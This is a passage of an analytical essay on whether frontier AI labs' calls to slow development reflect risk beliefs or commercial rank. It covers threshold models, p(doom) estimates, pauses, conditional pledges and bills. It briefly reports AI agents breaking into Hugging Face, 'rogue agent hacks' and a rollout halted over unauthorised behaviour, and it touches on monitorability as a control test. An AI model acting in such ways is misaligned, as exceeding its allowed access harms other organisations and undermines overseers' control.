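The three papers therefore disagree about how much of a laggard's progress comes from copying, which somebody could try to measure. A leader has more time to respond under an agreement with a copier than under one with a rival that has similar chips, even if both look equally far behind. Gan's 81 per cent merely follows from the assumed lag and catch-up time.

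## Telling a lab's beliefs about risk from its interests

In the models so far, every lab has the same estimate of the danger. Real labs disagree about how great the danger is, so a lab's vote on a proposal can reflect its beliefs as well as its interests.

Adding belief to the 24-month example helps to separate the two. Suppose that racing carries a risk p of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing, that a restraint removes the risk completely, and that each lab multiplies its average share of the revenue by the chance that no disaster happens. A lab accepts the restraint if

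share under the restraint ≥ share in a race × (1 − p),

that is, if p is at least 1 minus the ratio of the two shares. The laggard gets 35.8 per cent of the revenue by racing and 23.1 under a freeze, so it accepts the freeze only if it puts the risk of racing above 1 − 23.1/35.8, or 35 per cent. Half speed gives it 29.0 per cent, which makes the threshold 19 per cent. The leader gains share from both rules and would accept them even if it saw no danger at all. But the cap cuts its share from 64.2 to 55.4 per cent, so it accepts the cap only if it puts the risk above 14 per cent.

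If both labs put the risk at 10 per cent, the leader votes for the freeze and for half speed but against the cap, and the laggard does the opposite. They disagree about every proposal even though their risk estimates are the same. At 25 per cent, both would accept half speed or the cap but would still disagree about the freeze. If the leader instead puts the risk at 2 per cent and the laggard puts it at 40, both sign the freeze, the leader to protect its lead and the laggard because it fears the danger.

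A vote is therefore informative mainly when it goes against the voter's interest. A laggard that accepts this freeze must think racing is very dangerous, unless it gets something else in return. A leader might accept it whatever it believes about the risk. Refusals are harder to interpret, since a laggard that rejects the freeze may still put the risk at 30 per cent, which is high.

The thresholds also depend on how much of the risk the restraint removes and on how bad a disaster would be for the people deciding. The last column of the table assumes that they want to avoid a disaster as much as they want to earn the two labs' entire revenue.

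| Restraint | Lab that loses share | Threshold if the restraint removes all the risk | Threshold if it removes half | Threshold if it removes all the risk and disaster is worse than earning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Laggard | 35% | 52% | 9% |
| Half speed | Laggard | 19% | 32% | 5% |
| Cap 3 months above the leader | Leader | 14% | 24% | 5% |

If the leader is pulling away, it accepts a freeze only if it puts the risk above 10 per cent, half speed only above 4 per cent, and the cap only above 30 per cent. The laggard would accept any of the three whatever it believed about the risk.

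### What lab heads have said about the danger

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported in September that Amodei put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent, and that Musk put his p(doom), a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, at around 20 per cent. Altman gives no figure. In an interview published on 12 September, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, but that companies should not take the risk, "whether it's 10 or eight or six" (CNA, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI had never taken a 10 per cent risk of destroying humanity and never would (Mint, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*).

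Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from the company the same week, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing recklessly.

The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the head of a start-up, AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 1 October that he considers Amodei "deluded". According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), LeCun thinks that the AI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face that summer did what they were told inside badly designed test environments, and that such incidents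 are entirely preventable. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in mid-September that labs already have enough reason to make their models safe, because customers would not want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm they cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

The sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company is a newcomer that works on a different kind of AI, and De Agostini reports that LeCun worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction. Meta is not among the four biggest frontier labs by Berkowitz's count, and in the example a laggard that saw little danger would oppose both a freeze and half speed. But somebody who sincerely saw little danger would oppose both for the same reason, whatever his company's position in the race.

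The thresholds apply to the extra risk from two years of racing compared with two years of restraint, which none of these figures measures. If Hubinger's 10 per cent were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about 2 per cent in two years. A 10 per cent risk by the end of 2030, the kind that Altman called unacceptable, would come to about 5 per cent. A lab that cared only about revenue would ignore a risk that small and vote according to its interest on all three rules. Amodei's highest figure, 25 per cent, would change a lab's vote on half speed or the cap if the whole risk fell within those two years, but a laggard that believed it would still refuse the freeze.

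The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, since most people who worry about it expect it to grow with capability. Scribner points out that they also mean different things by doom, from extinction to a loss of control over society. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN in August that anybody who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Small differences between lab heads' figures therefore mean very little, but the difference between LeCun's and Amodei's is probably real.

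### Why the least worried lab tends to set the pace

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want the best for everyone, where any one of them can take an irreversible step alone. Each estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the step happens whenever the most optimistic of them favours it. It therefore happens too often, and more so as the group grows.

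Suppose four labs, none of them greedy or dishonest, independently estimate the risk of racing. The true risk is 20 per cent, each estimate is typically off by 10 points either way, and a lab races if its estimate is below 14 per cent. Each lab then has a 27 per cent chance of underestimating the risk enough to race, and the chance that at least one of the four does is 72 per cent. The lowest of the four estimates is on average about 10 per cent, half the true risk.

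In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that would match a rival's pause often wouldn't pause alone, so one lab with a low estimate of the risk can restart the race for labs with much higher estimates. An agreement that takes effect only if every lab signs gives the least worried lab a veto.

The opposite rule, under which any lab could halt all the others, would give control to the most worried lab. If the true risk were only 5 per cent and any estimate above 14 per cent stopped everyone, the four labs would stop needlessly 56 per cent of the time. So the curse supports combining estimates but doesn't by itself favour slowing down. If the four labs acted on their average estimate, the chance of racing when the true risk is 20 per cent would fall from 72 per cent to 12 per cent.

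Pooling estimates works only if the labs report them honestly, and each lab has a reason to skew its report to support the rule that suits it. Pooling also helps less if the labs make the same mistakes. They hire from one another and study the same incidents, so four labs may have only one or two independent opinions between them. The curse is then weaker too, because the lowest estimate will be closer to the rest.

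The curse may also have affected who runs the labs. People who think that building powerful AI is too dangerous mostly don't found AI companies, and some who change their minds leave, as Coxon did. Amodei writes that he once considered whether to work in the field at all, and decided that careful builders could reduce the risk. Others considered the same question and stayed out, and they have no say in how fast the labs go.

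### Restraint that cost something

One test of a lab's sincerity is whether it has given anything up, because a promise is informative only if a lab that didn't believe in the danger would be reluctant to make it. In the example, a leader that stops alone for six weeks cuts its average share from 64 to 57 per cent. If the leader considers only revenue, the delay is worthwhile only if it greatly reduces the risk, for instance from 20 per cent to under 11. A six-week delay at one lab is very unlikely to do that, so a leader that delays alone either cares about more than revenue or expects some other reward.

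Anthropic's largest claimed sacrifice was holding back Mythos for four months, until it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that on 21 October, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. Releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", he wrote, but the delay gave many companies time to secure their systems. By October, according to Constantin, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so defenders got a head start of only some months.

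Four months is a long delay when the median lead on Epoch's index has lasted about seven weeks. But Anthropic could still use Mythos internally, so the delay is good evidence that it took hacking seriously and weaker evidence that it would slow its own research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly but thinks that considerations outsiders could not see forced several of them. For example, a lab short of chips may hold back a large model because it can't yet serve it cheaply.

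The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November bears more directly on research. According to WPXI, no particular incident prompted it, and Anthropic will extend it beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. At six weeks, the delay is nearly as long as the median lead. However, Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept selling new models throughout, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. That rise is poor evidence that investors rewarded caution, because index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close.

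Amodei's own theory also weakens the evidence from restraint that puts a lab at a disadvantage. He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, as he asks them to, those companies take more interest in the practice. If he is right, some restraint benefits a lab enough to offset the disadvantage, and a lab that cared only about winning would practise it too. For this test, his best example may be Anthropic's filter against biological weapons. It blocks enough harmless questions that biologists joke about it and competitors advertise their looser rules. Any customer can see the filter working, and the disadvantage doesn't end after a few months.

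OpenAI's pauses mostly followed its own accidents. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for about two weeks, and in September Altman told *Fortune* that it had paused training of its most powerful models until it could present a safety argument, according to OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). On 28 September the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

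These pauses were probably expensive, but a company whose agents have just broken into another company has ordinary reasons to stop and fix the fault, just as a carmaker recalls cars with bad brakes. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI responds to accidents, but they don't settle whether it would slow down without one. The same applies to Anthropic's earlier pause, when it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer after incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

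Altman has also said that he would tell investors he was making a decision "extremely against your financial interest" if safety required it. He gives up nothing until he does so. He cited safety when he ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, but that may not have been a sacrifice. CNA notes that in June, when shares in Musk's SpaceX were tumbling after their listing, OpenAI was reportedly already considering waiting until 2027.

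Zuckerberg says that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and that it didn't ask any other lab to wait. If that is accurate, one of the least worried lab heads accepted a delay about as long as the one Amodei describes for Mythos. A lab can hold back a product because it isn't good enough yet, without believing that the race endangers everybody.

Delays that a government imposes shouldn't count as evidence of a lab's beliefs or its interests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

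### Positions kept after a change of rank

A lab that wants a restraint only because it is ahead would probably stop wanting it after falling behind. So if a lab still supports the same restraint after its rank changes, its motive is less likely to be commercial.

Amodei has opposed a complete pause fairly consistently. He writes that one made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic trailed OpenAI's GPT-4, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He still opposed a pause in November 2026, when Anthropic was first or joint first on the main indices. A leader whose rivals are catching up would gain from a freeze, so market share alone wouldn't predict his position. Opposing a pause would make sense for a leader that expected to pull away or feared Chinese labs outside the agreement, and he emphasises the second reason. His account of 2023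 is also a recollection, written three years later.

He did change his mind about slowing down, and he says he was persuaded by the speed at which AI now helps to build AI and by the Hugging Face incident. He published his first essay on 12 September, days after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index, and his second in November, when the two labs were level. In the second he asked for more and committed Anthropic to more, so his support for slowing down did not fade as Anthropic's rank improved. Altman began to talk about pacing in late July, before Astra came out, and continued after it led the index, although OKDIARIO reports that he added on 14 September that slowing down did not mean stopping.

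Both men pass, but the test was easy. The lead moved by only a couple of points, or a few weeks of progress, and a general call to slow down commits a lab to so little that it suits the leader and the laggard equally well. A better test would be whether a lab kept supporting a specific numerical limit after its rank on what the rule limits had clearly changed.

Anthropic also holds a belief that makes the test harder to apply. Amodei argues that a careful lab influences the others more if it is in front, though it still has some influence from further back. Calvin's complaints include an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A lab that believes this has both safety and commercial reasons to protect its lead, so observers can't tell from its behaviour which it is acting on. thezvi replies that a lab can set a good example from second place, and that Anthropic's approach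 also encourages others to race to superintelligence.

### Conditions attached to promises

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its models' safeguards were inadequate, but it rewrote the policy containing that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to thezvi, Calvin describes this as abandoning a unilateral commitment to slow or stop, and Amodei defends it as necessary flexibility.

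OpenAI included an equivalent clause in the April 2025 update to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

A lab can make a conditional promise like these in good faith. In Gan's model of three labs, a lab that holds back alone achieves less than a third of what a common rule would, so a lab that sincerely feared disaster might still refuse to go first. But a lab that cared only about its share would also offer to stop if others did, since in the example the leader gains from a joint six-week stop and loses from stopping alone. The offer is therefore consistent with any belief about the risk. The details of the condition are more revealing, particularly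 whether it could ever be met and whether anyone else could tell if it had been.

| Promise | When it lapses | Whether outsiders could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge since February 2026 | Anthropic has no significant lead | Partly, because public rankings miss unreleased models |
| OpenAI's safeguards under the 2025 policy | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Mostly, and OpenAI promised to announce it |
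| Anthropic's slowdown pledge of June 2026 | Any rival declines to do the same | Yes |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment | No |
| OpenAI's training pause of September 2026 | OpenAI can present a safety argument | Only if OpenAI publishes the argument |

Tech Trenches called the June pledge one "that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. That is a fair complaint about any promise that requires unanimity, since the least worried lab can block it. OpenAI's clause has a milder version of this problem because one careless competitor is enough to permit a change. But the clause doesn't require OpenAI to lower its safeguards, and since OpenAI must announce any change, using the clause would do some damage to its reputation.

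Anthropic's condition about its lead has a different weakness, because the pledge lapses when competitors are close, which is when a race is most dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If labs are only a few weeks apart, the pledge might rarely apply. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first had Mythos, so if Amodei is right that it was several months ahead then, the new pledge still applied.

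By late November the top labs were level on Epoch's index. Judging by public scores, Anthropic's pledge probably would not have required it to delay anything, but it delayed its next training run anyway. Unless Anthropic had a large hidden lead, it did more than it had promised, which is better evidence of its sincerity than the wording of the policy.

### Whether outsiders can check a delay

Anthropic is the only source for the dates of its training delay, as the blog Tech Trenches complains, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog makes the same complaint about the company's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research. Safety research is exempt, Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and Amodei does not say in his essay that anybody will check.

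Anthropic's defenders can point to the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. In it, Anthropic listed among the risks to investors that it had recently chosen to delay a training run by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and the blog Tech Trenches concedes that something was probably moved. The blog also complains that Anthropic's warnings tend to arrive near a product launch or a financing event, but the timing proves little, because a company that releases a new model every few weeks will have a launch near almost any announcement.

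Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in the labs. An evaluator with access to the logs of Anthropic's computing clusters could probably see whether a large training run had started, because such a run occupies many chips for weeks. The evaluator could also check which jobs used a new model during the 14 days.

In practice, access has been narrower than this requires. METR was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. thezvi writes that labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

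Even an evaluator with full access could not confirm what a lab would have done if it had not held back. A lab could plan a run for January, tell everyone that it had been due in November, and claim six weeks of restraint. An evaluator could catch this only if it knew the schedule before the lab announced the delay. Labs could easily solve that part of the problem by giving evaluators their training plans in advance.

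Published data could also help. In November, OpenAI released figures on how its models' perplexity after pre-training had improved over time and asked other labs to do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. If every lab published such a series, a delayed run should appear as a longer gap between results. But the labs would still be reporting on themselves, so a lab could hide a run by leaving it out.

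A delay that nobody can check may still be sincere and may still make the lab's own models safer. But it is much less useful for persuading rivals to slow down, because a rival that would match a real delay can't tell whether this one is real.

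## Checking the predictions against what labs have asked for

AI labs and the people who work in them have taken public positions on at least six proposals since 2023. A position fits the predictions if the lab's rank would have led it to take that position for commercial reasons alone. Based on the preferences in the two-lab example, a laggard that is catching up should like a cap and dislike a speed limit, and a leader should prefer the opposite. A floor with fixed costs should suit big labs better than small ones.

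### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The proposal, which most people called a pause, was in effect a cap at the leader's level, because a lab that had not yet matched GPT-4 could have carried on as before.

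In the two-lab example, a cap at that level is the worst outcome for the leader, because the laggard catches up in 4.8 months, before even a six-month cap ends. OpenAI's actual lead was about a year, so the pause might have erased half of it.

OpenAI did not sign the letter. At an MIT event that April, Altman said it missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If that was true, the cap would have barely restricted OpenAI during those six months, so his refusal to sign is weaker evidence of self-interest than it looks.

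Two months after the letter, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might take "something like a global surveillance regime". They suggested that labs could instead agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. A common maximum rate preserves the leader's gap, so OpenAI was suggesting a restraint that would have protected its lead after rejecting one that would have hurt it.

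Musk signed the letter. He had incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada thirteen days before it was published, and he announced xAI that July. A newcomer without a model loses nothing from a ceiling at GPT-4's level and gains time to hire, so his signature is consistent with his position behind the leading labs. It is also consistent with his warnings about AI since 2014. Emad Mostaque also signed. He then ran Stability AI, which also trailed OpenAI in language models.

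Google and Anthropic don't match the prediction that trailing labs will support a cap. Google had opened its weaker chatbot, Bard, to the public the day before the letter, and Anthropic was also behind GPT-4. Both stood to gain from the cap, but neither company's leaders signed. Amodei has since compared studying the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from bacteria. These refusals aren't clear evidence against the theory, though, because a trailing lab that expects to overtake the leader may also reject a cap.

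### California's bill in 2024

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have set minimum safety requirements for the largest models, those that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the biggest models while smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

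OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and got several of them. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk called it a tough call but said that California should probably pass it.

Every one of these positions is the opposite of what company size would predict. If fixed costs weigh most on small labs, Google, Meta and OpenAI should have welcomed the bill, and Anthropic and the year-old xAI should have opposed it. Google and Meta could easily have afforded audits, and OpenAI earned several times as much as Anthropic.

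However, the costs were not all fixed. For the most serious violations, the state could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat, so a lab that trained bigger models risked larger penalties. If those penalties mattered more to the companies than the paperwork did, all five positions fit the predictions. The public record doesn't show which cost each company had in mind, and the companies gave other reasons. OpenAI said that Washington, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Meta objected that a developer who published a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could be liable for what other people did with it. That problem comes from how Meta releases its models, and Meta would have faced it even as the leading lab.

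More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign the bill. Some of them worked for companies that were trying to stop it.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down later, including the technical means, which they said the world lacked, rather than a freeze, a cap, a speed limit or a floor.

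Anthropic was at or near the top of the public rankings that summer, and Meta was well behind. Of the first 20 names on the list, eight were at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines, a start-up. The 20 included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but Amodei was the only one who headed one of the four biggest labs, and none of them worked for Musk. Rank predicts very little here, because asking for tools requires almost no sacrifice from either a leader or a laggard.

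The letter may still have been useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need ways to coordinate. More than a thousand signatures from rival companies could change what each lab expects of the others, and those expectations matter most when pacing and racing are both stable outcomes. But the letter is not binding, and in the laboratory experiments non-binding announcements did little to help unequal firms.

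Much of the debate that followed was about when it would be wise to slow down. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi notes that the Hugging Face break-in then further alarmed many people.

A month earlier, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's conditions were that all the leading labs take part and that each have a credible way to show it had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

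### Amodei's essay of September 2026

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside the labs, coordination among companies in democracies on standards and on the rate of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step amounts to a limit on the rate of progress, but he gave no number for it.

OpenAI led Anthropic by about seven weeks of progress on Epoch's index, with Google, Musk's company and Meta behind them. By Berkowitz's timing, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and Altman agreed after two and a half hours. Hassabis replied after nine hours, calling the essay's direction correct and adding that the details needed working through. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed that day, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia,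 which sells the chips, disagreed.

Zuckerberg then rejected an industry-wide slowdown. His answer fits Meta's rank, because a lagging lab that hopes to catch up has no reason to want one. OpenAI's endorsement also fits, but only weakly, because a two-point lead gives it little to protect.

Based on their labs' rank, Hassabis and Musk should have sided with Zuckerberg. One explanation is that both are more worried than he is. Another is that politics had changed what would happen if the companies didn't slow down together. Berkowitz suggests that slowing down together may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms they didn't choose. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Sanders was pushing for a forced pause.

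That threat can change a laggard's answer. If the laggard in the two-lab example thinks the government is more than about 54 per cent likely to impose a freeze unless the labs slow themselves, it will prefer half speed to racing. So a laggard that cared only about money might have endorsed the essay if it thought Congress was likely enough to impose a freeze.

Amodei's requests to other countries suit a leader better. Huamani and Chan describe several levels of agreement, starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Tests before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compared that limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. Such a treaty lowers the danger without changing who is ahead, so the leading country gives up very little.

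Meta also shows the problem with assuming that everyone at a company holds the same view. Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist, signed the July letter and warned that AI was progressing faster than society might be ready for. Two months later, Meta's chief executive saw no need for the industry to slow. Their positions don't strictly conflict, since a person can want a way to slow AI down without wanting to use it yet. But Meta's place behind the leading labs doesn't explain why Zhao sounded alarmed and the chief executive did not.

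### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, capability or computing power.

Zuckerberg and Huang, who had rejected the slowdown two weeks earlier, signed alongside Altman and Amodei, who had called for one. Any company would accept a minimum standard this low, whatever its rank or its view of the danger, so the signatures don't help distinguish the theories. They show what the six could agree on once the terms no longer affected anyone's lead.

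Amodei welcomed the accord but did not think it was enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argued that a single company breaking its voluntary promises could put the public at risk.

### Two proposals on 30 November 2026

By late November Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch's index. On the 30th each published terms, hours apart. Amodei wrote an outline for a law on frontier AI companies with five parts, and Diario TI gives the terms in most detail:

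- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as when they released it, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, for loss of control and for threats to national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
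- Outside evaluators would work inside each lab, much as supervisors do inside banks.
- A significantly more capable model could not help build the next one for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds that no model could cross without matching progress on safety. Amodei gave no values for them.

In September he had mentioned two ways to do the last of these, including a limit on the computing power that labs use for capability research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing power only slows it down, according to a second newsletter by Parekh, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Parekh thinks the testing rule and the thresholds together come close to a licence to train. He also points out that a limit on computing power would directly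 cut demand for Nvidia's chips, which thresholds would not.

Altman and Brockman proposed, for OpenAI, shifting limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The labs would share these limits as standards, and a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the test would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman admitting that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

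OpenAI would measure the thresholds mainly by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity captures what a model learns by predicting text but may miss much of what later training adds, so the limit would be looser for a lab that gets more out of later training. Outsiders could not yet rank the labs on the measure meant to limit them, because OpenAI had published its own scores but was still urging other labs to do the same. Amodei called the metric a step towards a common yardstick.

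Both proposals contain a cap that lifts when a lab shows that its models are safe. Unlike a fixed cap, this kind tends to favour a leader slightly, so both labs' requests fit their rank. For leading labs that know a lot about safety, it is about as favourable as a cap can be. But people who sincerely wanted safety to keep up with capability would ask for the same thing.

The waiting period is harder to explain by rank. It would probably set Anthropic back a lot, because its own models already speed up its research so much. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days apart. If both had counted as significantly more capable, its researchers would have received each model for capability work at about the time the next one came out. A company that only wanted to protect its position would probably have left this rule out. OpenAI did leave it out, although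 its GPT-6.2 Astra had just reached the company's own High threshold for self-improvement.

The two labs differed most on the role of government. Amodei wants an agency with the power to stop a training run. Altman and Brockman mention no role for government and no enforcement, although Altman had welcomed a federal framework for safety standards in September. The labs were level, so rank can't explain this disagreement.

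OpenAI and Anthropic shared a motive that had little to do with rank. OpenAI had paused training in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic had just put off its next training run. A lab that has already slowed down gains if everyone else has to slow down too.

Amodei also paired his domestic rules with restraints on Chinese rivals. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, to block remote access to data centres from China, and to crack down on distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the output of another lab's model. American labs are ahead of Chinese ones. Limits on chips slow a laggard's own research and limits on distillation slow its copying, so this part of the plan is what we would expect a leader to want. Amodei argues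 that it makes slowing down at home feasible.

### What Google did that autumn

Google published no plan of its own on 30 November. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on Freedom Bunker, a site that mostly reposts other people's articles, counts four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, most recently Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. It quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

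Hassabis endorsed slowing down, and his company then released models faster than before. This was not like a cartel member cheating on a deal, because no agreement forbade the releases, and some of the models must have been in training before the essay came out. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The endorsements did not stop these labs from selling new models, but we can't tell from the releases whether any lab's research slowed.

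### The charge of regulatory capture

In reply to the September essay, David Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Altman had already said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. Both companies later held back some training, which partly did what Sacks asked, although outsiders could not check all of this restraint.

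In October Sacks made a more specific complaint about a bill that Anthropic had drafted and was showing to Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 computing operations. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

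He had a point about the threshold of 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run gets 40 per cent of that, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Many start-ups could raise that much. Two years earlier, SB 1047 had set its threshold ten times higher and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

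The reply depends on the rest of the definition. Anthropic's published framework also sets a minimum for revenue or research spending. A bill with the same test would exempt nearly every start-up, no matter how cheap training became. By November Amodei wanted the law to cover only frontier companies. Sacks made his career in venture capital, which gives him his own reasons to care about start-ups.

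Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, objected to the November version because it covers only frontier labs. He argued that those labs can afford large legal teams, so they would write the rules and shut out competitors. Sacks complained of nearly the opposite, that the rules reach too far down. The blog Tech Trenches avoids this contradiction by arguing that the rules hurt companies trying to move from just below the frontier to just above it, since they would pay for the same tests and evaluators as a company that had recently raised $81 billion on the stock market.

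That is a fair objection to the parts of Amodei's plan that impose fixed costs. It doesn't apply to the waiting period, which has little effect on a newcomer until it builds a model significantly more capable than earlier ones.

A bill that Anthropic drafted in private supports the critics' case better than its essays do. Tech Trenches describes the 37-page October draft, which *Politico* first reported. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said it would have cancelled parts of SB 53, a California law Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Within days, an Anthropic policy lead said the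 company would change the language on state laws.

A big company that wanted to capture its regulator would ask for something like that draft, with one weak national standard and a high bar for intervention. Amodei takes the opposite position in the November essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". thezvi quotes him as adding that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for the harm it causes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies AI law, said that Anthropic's lobbying had aimed at minimal oversight, whatever its essays proposed. Once Anthropic backs the text of an actual bill, it will be clearer whether the essay replaced the draft.

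Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics wanted the proposals to go further. Common Dreams reported that Representative Casar responded to Amodei's essay by repeating his call to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### Mistral, Chinese labs and open weights

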